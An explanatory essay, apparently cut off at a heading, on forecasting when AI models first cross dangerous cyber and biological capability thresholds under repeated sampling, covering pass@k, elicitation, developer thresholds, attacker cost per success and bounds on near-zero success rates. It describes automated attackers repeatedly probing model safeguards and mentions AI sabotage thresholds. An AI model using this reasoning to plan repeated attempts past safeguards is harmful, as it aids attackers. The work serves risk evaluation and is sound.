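# Forecasting when AI systems first reach dangerous capabilities under repeated sampling

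## Why the first success comes before reliable success

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are estimates of when AI systems will first be able to do, or help someone do, something that could cause mass harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers and governments need them to know when safeguards must be ready. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a system tries a set of tasks and evaluators record the share it completes. That share, often averaged over a handful of tries, is a poor guide to when a task first becomes possible. A system that fails a task 999 times in 1,000 scores close to zero on it, but someone who can run it a few thousand times will probably see it succeed.

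### Dangerous-capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. For cyber attacks, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets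 when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model then in development. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that Astra meets the threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security customers. The threshold's wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. The word "can" makes the threshold hard to forecast. It might mean once in ten thousand tries or nine times out of ten, and the two readings give different dates.

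### Attempts, and the chance that one of them succeeds

An attempt is one independent run of a system at a task, from a fresh start to success or a set limit. It may be a single answer or a long piece of work. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), where a model was given real software faults to repair, one attempt was a whole session of finding and editing files, however many exchanges that took. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of agents that build software by operating a computer, every attempt begins in a fresh workspace. Several checks on one piece of work still count as one attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls it a category error to count the test cases run on a single program as separate attempts.

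Attempts at the same task differ because a language model's output is partly random. For each next token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a probability for every candidate, and software draws one. An early draw can change everything after it, leading to a different plan or a different guess at where the flaw lies. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely candidate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt and at 0.8 when it had 100, because variety helps when only one attempt needs to succeed. The same randomness affects safety tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found a minority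 of failures among mostly safe outputs. Three or fewer samples per prompt were too few to infer how often those failures occur.

Write p for the per-attempt success rate, the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. Two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. What remains is the probability that at least one of the k succeeds, which researchers call pass@k:

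pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take p = 0.001. A hundred attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, 1,000 attempts give 63%, and 3,000 give 95%. The median number of attempts to the first success is the k at which 0.999^k falls to one half, so k = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693. (The mean is 1/p = 1,000. It lies above the median because an unlucky streak can run to several thousand failures.)

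A system has an even chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts if p, its chance of success on each attempt, is only about 0.07%. Reliable success, meaning success in a stated large share of attempts such as 50% or 80%, requires a p at least 700 times as high. If successive systems improve gradually at the task, one will reach the lower threshold well before any reaches the higher one. A large enough jump between two systems could pass both thresholds at once, so this order is very likely but not certain, and the size of the gap is an open question.

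Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) state in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the formula holds when each attempt is an independent draw with the same fixed p. The formula doesn't cover anyone who learns from failure, for example by repairing code after reading the error message or by rewording a prompt that the model refused. A persistent attacker does this, and may well succeed in fewer attempts than the formula predicts. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. Brown and colleagues ran eight small models from the Pythia family 10,000 times on each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none.

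### Where pass@k comes from, and how best-of-n differs

The measure grew out of research on code generation, where a program either passes its tests or fails. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated plain-language descriptions of programs into C++ and reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs solved within a budget of B trials. A budget of 100 raised this rate from about 25% to 44.7%. The search worked down a ranked list of candidates, so the trials were not independent draws.

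Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used the idea to evaluate Codex, a language model trained on public code. They gave pass@k its now widely used form and a way to estimate it from a limited number of samples. On 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The value of p varied widely between problems, and on three of them it was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten attempts have an 84% chance of solving the second of these, and 100 attempts have a 39% chance of solving the third.

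All of this counts a task as solved if any output is correct, but someone still has to find that output. Best-of-n takes n outputs and keeps the one a scorer rates highest, so it equals pass@n only if the scorer always identifies a correct output when there is one. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests were used to pick from 100 samples. Picking the sample with the highest average probability per token, according to the model, solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from a single sample. Brown and colleagues found a wider gap in mathematics. When a small Llama model generated 10,000 answers per problem, at least one was right for 98.44% of problems. Majority voting and reward models (models trained to grade answers) gained almost nothing from the extra samples. The largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

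For dangerous tasks, the risk from repeated sampling depends heavily on whether the actor can tell which attempts succeed. An intruder often can, by running each exploit and seeing whether it opens the machine. A novice with a thousand candidate laboratory protocols has no such easy check, and each real trial takes time and materials. Pass@k at large k is therefore probably a closer measure of risk in cyber attacks than in biology.

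### What an average hides

A system can average 1% success per attempt on two sets of tasks for different reasons. In the first set, it has a 1% chance of solving each task on any attempt. In the second, it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. A test with one attempt per task gives the same expected score on both sets. With more attempts, the expected share of tasks solved at least once rises in the first set but stays at 1% in the second.

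| Attempts per task | Solved, if every task has p = 1% | Solved, if one task in 100 has p = 100% and the rest have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

For the even set, a forecaster who treats the 1% as the system's limit will expect the danger far later than it arrives. If the forecaster instead applies the formula to the uneven set using 1%, it will predict that 100 attempts solve about 62 more tasks in every hundred than the system can ever solve.

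These sets are the two extremes. If a set of tasks has an average per-attempt success rate of m, its average pass@k must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, but m alone does not determine where in that range it falls. It cannot be lower than m because extra attempts cannot undo a success. It cannot be higher than 1 − (1 − m)^k because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more slowly as p, a task's per-attempt success rate, grows, so spreading the rates out around the same average can only lower the average pass@k.

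Real tests fall in between, sometimes near the bottom. Brown and colleagues ran Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on competitive programming problems and saw the share solved climb from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. That is a 300-fold rise, but had all the problems shared the same p, the formula would have given about 86%. GPT-6 Astra offers a current case on the game-building tasks of *CUA-SWE*. It solved 11 of 29 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three, where equal rates would have led one to expect 22. (With so few tasks, chance may account for part of the shortfall.)

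Forecasters need to distinguish tasks that a model cannot solve from tasks that it solves unreliably, as *Blind Spots* (2026) does. That study gave each model 32 attempts at command-line tasks. A small model, Tmax-9B, solved 84.0% of one task set at least once, more than the 72.8% that the larger GLM-5.2 solved in a single attempt. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, a Grok model in one setting completed 22 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but completed none of them all eight times. Such a system is too unreliable for clerical work, but one success may be enough for a dangerous task, so the number of tasks solved at least once matters more there than the number solved every time.

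Averages can also mislead within a single task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model completed 22 steps on average, but took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. If the true success rate is near 30%, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one takeover. However, ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

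### More attempts, more varied prompts, better elicitation

Success can come earlier than an average suggests for three reasons, which affect different quantities. The first is that more attempts raise k without changing p. This is the case worked through above, and the only one the formula covers by itself.

The value of p varies between prompts, because the wording of a request affects how likely the model is to comply and to answer well. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these success rates at Anthropic and found that many prompts that seem to fail do occasionally produce the unwanted output, often less than once in a hundred samples. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest rates. A test of hundreds or thousands of prompts can easily include none of these, while deployed models answer billions of requests a day.

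Suppose 999 wordings of a request each succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and one other wording succeeds once in five. The average success rate across all 1,000 wordings is 0.03%. Someone who tries each wording once has a 28% chance of at least one success. That chance would be under 10% if the best wording were as weak as the others. Someone who finds the best wording and tries it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

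Elicitation means getting a system to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, longer runs or further training. Better elicitation raises p itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on one of its test suites and uses a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. AISI does this to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that the limits understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the token limit, and the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. Even a modest gain matters when p is small. If better tools raise p from 0.001 to 0.005, the chance of a success within 100 attempts rises from 9.5% to 39%.

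Better elicitation is sometimes hard to distinguish from a better system. In the same AISI post, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulated attack in three of ten. Further training may have added ability or brought out ability that was already there, and we can't tell which from the success counts alone.

### Two dates a forecast may aim at

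A forecast could target the date of the first system able to succeed within N attempts, where N is the number of attempts the forecast assumes an actor can make. Because this is a property of the system, evaluators can in principle test for it before release. The forecast must also fix a probability of success within those N attempts. For even odds, the chance of success per attempt, p, has to reach roughly 0.69/N. AISI's April result gives a date of this general kind, for one simulated network and ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

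The other target is the date when anyone first succeeds. It depends on how many people try, which systems they can reach, how skilfully they prompt them and whether safeguards stop them. The two dates can fall in either order. A system with p at one in a million has a 0.1% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly appear incapable in a test of that size. If 1,000 people each made 1,000 independent attempts with it, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. But a system may also be quite capable of the task for months before anyone with access to it tries. Tests of p can provide most of what is needed to forecast the other date, but forecasting the first success also requires an estimate of how many people will try and how often, which no capability test provides.

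## Defining the crossing and the number of attempts

To forecast the first system able to succeed within N attempts, a forecaster has to define the event precisely enough that two people with the same evidence would give it the same date. This means choosing tasks that represent the danger and deciding whether the system must solve just one or some share of them. The forecaster also has to fix N, specify what help the system may have (tools, source code, a human expert), and name who judges whether an attempt succeeded. A system that breaks into one of 20 test machines once in 500 attempts could be past the threshold or far below it, depending on which reasonable choices the forecaster makes.

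### How developers word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has four capability thresholds. The first covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second covers novel weapons of this kind, and a model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and skill at subterfuge to carry out sabotage, and the fourth concerns the automation of research. None includes a success rate or a number of attempts, and none covers cyber attacks.

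The research threshold comes closest to something a forecaster could measure. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets it, if automation is a plausible cause. The cost limit works rather like an attempt budget, because a system that needs so many retries that it costs ten times as much as the staff has not crossed. Anthropic admits that, for the most part, it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so forecasting one of these crossings largely means forecasting the company's own judgement.

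The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in April 2026, because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and it revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. A year earlier, the lower of its two research thresholds had been the full automation of entry-level research work. A forecast question that was written then and used a phrase like "Anthropic's AI research threshold" would now refer to a threshold that is much harder to reach. Questions should quote the threshold in full and give its version number.

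OpenAI's High level for cyber attacks is just as hard to define precisely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this vague and objects to the word "automating", since AI could make human attackers far more effective well before it automates their work. A second definition, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, would cover such a model. It includes the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and OpenAI assesses this risk "holistically". A model could therefore meet one of OpenAI's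 definitions well before the other.

### What counts as a solved task

Evaluators have to turn such wording into tests with scoring rules. OpenAI's staff reviewed past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI paired each skill with a test, and the scoring rules for at least two of the tests differ sharply.

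The first skill is tested with capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the model must break into a program or machine to retrieve a hidden string of text. The model works on a Linux machine with common attack tools installed and tries each professional-level challenge 16 times. OpenAI reports pass@12, so one success in 12 attempts can be enough to count a challenge as solved. OpenAI calculates this "over the best set of rollouts", which leaves some doubt about the method. If one run in 16 succeeds, 12 runs picked at random include it three times in four, while the best 12 always do.

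OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, where the model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI reports pass@1 over three runs, the average share that succeed. A model with a 6% chance on every challenge would score about 52% under the capture-the-flag rule and 6% under the CVE-Bench rule.

Forecasters can't assume that other developers allow repeated attempts. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-n, and said it was tracking these gaps. Forecasters also need a rule for counting refusals. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model look less capable than it is.

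The attempt budget can by itself determine whether a question resolves yes. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. If the event were "a model solves 60% of SRE-Bench", Sol would meet it with four attempts per task but not with one. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, a collection of mathematics problems, where the run with a fixed budget solved two problems and all attempts together reportedly solved five. A question asking for three solved problems would resolve no on the first count and yes on the second.

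OpenAI already uses an attempt budget when it tests safeguards. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers get n attempts to obtain harmful help, and the model passes only if it gives none in all n. This is pass@k seen from the defender's side. If each attack worked independently once in 100 times, the model would withstand 100 of them only 37% of the time. (The attackers in this test adjust to the model's replies, so the real figure need not follow the formula.)

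### What "cannot rule out" means for a forecast

OpenAI's route from High to Critical shows that the answer to a forecast question can depend heavily on which statement it counts as the event. By December 2025, the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

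On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in this domain. The model had passed all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", test results that serve as warnings. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but was taking precautions because it could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits" High. A question about when a model first reaches High would therefore resolve that day if judged by Altman's post but stay open if judged by the system card.

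On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra meets the Critical threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and on 1 September OpenAI designated the model Critical. A forecasting question with a deadline of 31 August would resolve yes if the 7 August statement counts as a crossing and no if only the designation does.

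The September designation rested on benchmark results and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on that version, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the assessments led by human experts, it built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's protections and another that took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

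These results are impressive, but they are hard to compare with the wording of the threshold. One route to Critical requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system, and doesn't give the number of attempts or say how much the experts helped. The company may well have had more evidence than it published. But a forecaster who had defined "many" as ten systems and "without human intervention" as no expert involvement could not have determined from the announcement whether the results met that requirement.

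"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and the ability may arrive before or after anyone uses the phrase. A model may have the ability for weeks before anyone runs a test hard enough to raise the suspicion. Or the tests may be so easy that a model passes all of them without having the ability. OpenAI allows for this when it calls strong results on its three cyber tests necessary but not sufficient. The phrase also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. One company might use it when it puts the chance at 10%, and another only at 50%.

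Companies also act differently on similar doubts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. OpenAI, with a comparable doubt in the same month, treated its model as High. A forecaster who pooled the two companies' announcements would be mixing different standards of proof.

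Forecasters should ask about these events separately. Someone who needs to know when safeguards will start should forecast the first "cannot rule out", because OpenAI has acted on it both times. It switched on its High safeguards in February, and in August it paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its stricter controls. Someone who wants to know what attackers could do should define a test that doesn't depend on the company's announcement. A forecast that does depend on the announcement should allow for how cautious the people behind it are. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

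### From money to a number of attempts

How large should N be? For cyber attacks, one answer starts from what an attacker can spend. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, observe that tests of security agents commonly measure peak offensive ability under generous computing budgets, and they propose taking cost into account. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, has a simple way to do it. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. That is the same as the average cost of a run divided by the success rate:

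expected cost per success = c / p

Irregular calculates the cost per success for a leading model on two of its own challenges. On the first, which involves a program that uses encryption incorrectly, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On the second, which requires moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, since many attackers could afford these sums.

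The expected cost is an average, and an unlucky attacker pays more. By the formula for pass@k, an attacker on the network challenge has an even chance of success after about 17 attempts, or roughly $680, but needs 71 attempts and about $2,850 for a 95% chance. To turn a budget into a number of attempts, divide it by the cost of one attempt:

N = B / c

With $1,000, an attacker can make 262 attempts at the encryption challenge and 24 at the network challenge. The chance of at least one success is about 99% for the encryption challenge and about 64% for the network challenge.

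Irregular's two success rates are probably based on only a few successes. Irregular doesn't publish the number of runs, but the percentages fit one success in 60 runs and one in 24, or two and five in 120. If there was only one success behind each rate, the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower than the figure given.

Nearly all of the $965 is spent on failed runs. A successful run on the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to a limit of 1,000 steps. If every successful run cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each attempt at $10 would pay about $240 per success. The cut-off is therefore part of the definition of an attempt, and a forecast that gives N without it is incomplete.

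Falling prices complicate the choice further. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. On the network challenge, a tenfold fall in price would mean that $1,000 buys 248 attempts, making success almost certain with no change to the model. A system that has been on the market for months can therefore cross a threshold set in dollars, whereas crossing one set in attempts requires a better system or better use of the same one. Either crossing can be forecast, provided that the question specifies the unit and the forecaster includes a price trend in the dollar version. Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can recalculate the costs later.

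Costs also differ between attackers. A skilled group that builds its own tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluators did, while an unskilled group that can't reproduce their scaffold may pay more. If no run has solved a task, the useful figure is how much the evaluators spent before stopping. As Irregular points out, a failure after $10,000 of attempts means far more than a failure after $2.

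### When a failed attempt has a price

The sums above assume that failure costs only money. In an attack on a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then close the way in. Suppose that each failure has a probability d of doing this. An attacker with unlimited money then succeeds before the alarm with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt succeeds with Irregular's probability of 4.16% (p) and each failure has a 10% chance of raising the alarm (d), the chance of succeeding before the alarm is 30%. If d is 50%, that chance drops to 8%, and more spending can't raise it. Even odds would require p to be about 9% in the first case and 33% in the second. Against one closely watched target, the success rate per attempt therefore matters much more than the budget.

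If the same attacker has 100 such networks to target and d is 10%, they should expect to break into about 30 of them after about 730 attempts. The cost per success is again $965, because an attacker who trips an alarm moves on to the next network with the same odds. Expected cost per success suits attackers who don't mind which target they hit. Irregular makes the same distinction, and leaves aside skilled state groups that attack a particular system and would suffer serious consequences if the defenders noticed.

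Checking an attempt also costs money. The cost is close to zero for an exploit, but for a laboratory protocol it is often far more than the cost of the attempt itself. If checking one attempt costs v, the expected cost per success becomes (c + v)/p. Suppose a protocol costs $1 to generate and $2,000 to test, each test takes two weeks, and p is 1%. The expected cost is then about $200,000, and the work takes nearly four years if the trials run one after another. Generating ten times as many protocols wouldn't help, but a scorer that rejected nine in ten of the bad protocols and kept all the good ones would cut the cost to about $22,000. So N in biology should be the number of trials that an actor could run, and a forecaster should watch how well models judge protocols as closely as how well they write them.

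Developers mostly test this domain with written questions. In one of OpenAI's tests, models look for errors in laboratory protocols. The company uses 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert in a group of 12, as an indicative threshold. Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on the test. In the GPT-5.3-Codex evaluations, every model beat the median expert on virology questions but scored below the median expert on questions about common published protocols.

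### Whether one success should count

A rare success counts as a crossing only if it is worth something to the attacker, and it often is. An attacker needs to find a flaw only once, because they can reuse a working exploit until the software's maker fixes the flaw. The two unknown flaws that Astra used during OpenAI's testing would have been just as dangerous if it had found them on the thousandth attempt. The case for counting rare successes is strongest where targets are plentiful, failures carry few consequences and a machine checks the result. It holds only if the attacker couldn't buy the same result more cheaply from a person.

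The opposing view is that severe harm requires dependable performance. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model lacked the required consistency in operations, reasoning that an attacker needs consistency to do damage at scale and avoid detection. A multi-stage attack on one guarded network fits this view, and so does Anthropic's research threshold, since a system that replaces a research staff has to do their work day after day. There is also a practical argument that if one success settles the question, one attempt scored as a success without showing the ability is enough to date the crossing wrongly.

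The choice of definition can change which model counts as the first to cross, as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex show. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, where one success in a dozen attempts can count, so a forecast about peak ability at finding exploits would have treated the two alike. A forecast that also required consistency would have placed the crossing at the later model. But on CVE-Bench, OpenAI reports only a small gain in consistency, from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the difference is about three runs in 102, which chance alone could produce. OpenAI had other evidence, including its tests on an emulated network, but this benchmark is weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was more consistent.

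Neither rule is right for every danger, so the forecaster should choose the rule based on the actor. The table gives three possible definitions, with illustrative figures.

| Choice | Criminals attacking many ordinary systems | A state attacking one guarded network | A novice trying to make a known pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Flaws in widely used software | A full attack on a monitored copy of a network | A complete laboratory procedure with a harmless substitute |
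| What counts | One task solved once | Success in half of all attempts | One product that passes a laboratory check |
| Attempt budget (N) | 250, or $1,000 at $4 each | 1 | 10 laboratory trials |
| Help allowed | Public tools | Expert operators and custom tools | The model and published instructions |
| Judge | An automatic check, then a person who reads the record | Independent testers, who also count alarms | Laboratory staff |

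Even odds require a p on one task of 0.28% in the first column, 50% in the second, and 6.7% in the third. Evaluators can check the 50% figure with a few dozen runs. The 0.28% figure is harder to check, because a model at exactly that level would fail all 16 of the runs that OpenAI gives each capture-the-flag challenge about 96% of the time.

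## Estimating a success rate close to zero

Evaluators often run a system 16, 30 or perhaps 100 times on a very hard task without a single success. The measured success rate is then zero, but the true rate, p, may be higher, so a forecaster has to work out how large p could be.

### What a run of failures rules out

The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

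(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 attempts, 0.05^(1/30) is 0.905 and the bound is 9.5%. So a system that fails 30 times in a row may still succeed almost once in ten. There is a shortcut for larger n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, which gives p ≈ 3/n. (Some software puts 2.5% in each tail instead and gives about 3.7/n, or 11.6% for 30 attempts, so a report should name the bound it uses.)

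A forecaster cares less about p than about the chance of at least one success within the attempt budget N. Putting the bound into the formula for pass@k gives an upper bound on that chance:

1 − 0.05^(N/n)

| Attempts, all failed (n) | Upper bound on p | Approximation 3/n | Upper bound on success within 100 attempts | Upper bound on success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
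| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 58,404 | 0.0051% | 0.0051% | 0.5% | 5% |

A test the same size as the attacker's budget therefore rules out very little, since n failures leave the chance of success in the next n attempts as high as 95%. To show that N attempts have at most a chance r of success, the evaluator needs

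n = N × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

failures in a row. For r = 5% that is 58.4 times N, or about 58,000 clean attempts for a budget of 1,000. At the two run costs that Irregular published, $3.81 and $40.18, the test would cost about $223,000 or $2.3 million, while the attacker would spend $3,810 or $40,180. Settling for "less than an even chance" brings the ratio down to 4.3, which is more realistic but also much less reassuring.

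These bounds assume that every failure was a fair trial of the ability. Thirty runs with a broken tool, or thirty refusals, give the same 9.5% bound but provide no evidence about the ability. The bounds also assume that all the attempts were at the same task. If the evaluator makes one attempt at each of 30 tasks and all fail, the average p across the tasks is at most 9.5% by the same test, but p on any single task could be as high as 95%.

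Published safety results often include zeros of this kind. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) argues that "zero is not a rate" and cites an evaluation that found no misgrading by a model in 2,800 runs. The upper bound there is 0.11%, and at that rate the chance of at least one case in the next 1,000 runs would be 66%. Developers have the same problem when they want to prove that a system almost never fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers models that should fail less than once in 100,000 runs. Showing this by plain sampling would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

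### What a prior adds

The 95% in these bounds means that a system with p above 9.5% would produce a test with no successes less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that p lies below 9.5%. To get that probability, a forecaster needs a prior, a distribution for p before the test.

The beta distribution makes the sums easy. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then n failures turn it into Beta(a, b + n). A uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1), and the 95% bound becomes

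1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

For 30 failures this is 9.2%, almost the same as before. Other reasonable priors give lower figures. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a standard choice and puts more weight near 0 and 1. The last prior in the table gives equal weight to each factor of ten between one in a million and one.

| Prior | 95% bound on p after 30 failures | Chance of success in the next 1,000 attempts, after 30 failures | The same, after 1,000 failures |
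|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9.2% | 97% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 6.2% | 83% | 29% |
| Equal weight per factor of ten | 1.8% | 36% | 11% |

After 30 failures, the forecast for 1,000 attempts depends mostly on the prior. Even after 1,000 failures, the forecasts from different priors differ by a factor of more than four. The uniform prior is a strong assumption about a hard task, even though it looks neutral, because it gives only a 1% chance, before any testing, that p is below 1%. Giving equal weight to each factor of ten in p is closer to how people think about a task that no system has yet done, but the forecast then depends on the lower limit chosen for p. Moving that limit from one in a million to one in a billion cuts the forecast after 30 failures from 36% to 21%.

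Related results are a better basis for the prior than either convention. If the previous model succeeded once in 2,000 attempts and the new one does better on related tasks, values of p below one in 10,000 become hard to defend. *HiBayES* (2025), a framework for Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations, formalises this use of related results. It is also meant to show whether a model has reached a stated threshold or lies within the margin of error. When the data contain no successes, a forecaster should give the estimate under at least two priors, so that readers can see how much of it came from the test rather than the prior.

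### Google DeepMind's substitutes for more attempts

Tens of thousands of runs may be practical for a short puzzle but not for a task that takes an agent hours. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate low success rates from fewer runs. They tested agents on tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and used four estimation methods, moving to the next when one gave no estimate.

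They started with end-to-end runs, which are ordinary attempts at the whole task. If none succeeded, they divided the task into milestones, subtasks that the agent is supposed to complete in a fixed order. For each milestone, they started the agent as though it had already completed the earlier ones and counted how often it completed the next. Multiplying these conditional success rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

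p = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1)

M1 means the agent has completed the first milestone, and P(M2 | M1) is the chance that it completes the second from there.

When the agent made no progress on a milestone, a human expert helped it using a method called expert best-of-N, where N is the number of options the model writes at each step and is unrelated to the attempt budget. Software sorts the options by the probability the model assigns to them, and the expert picks the first one that seems to move the task forward. Picking the i-th option counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of information from the expert, which is 1 bit for the first option, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. A total of b bits converts to a success probability of 2^−b, so each choice multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

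As a last resort, the evaluators took a solution written by a person and multiplied together the probabilities that the model gave to each token of the solution's actions and reasoning. The product is the chance that the model would produce exactly this solution, so the true success rate can't be lower, but it can be far higher. For example, if the model gave each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, the product would be about 10^−46, even though the model might solve the task most of the time in slightly different words.

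### How milestones did when tested

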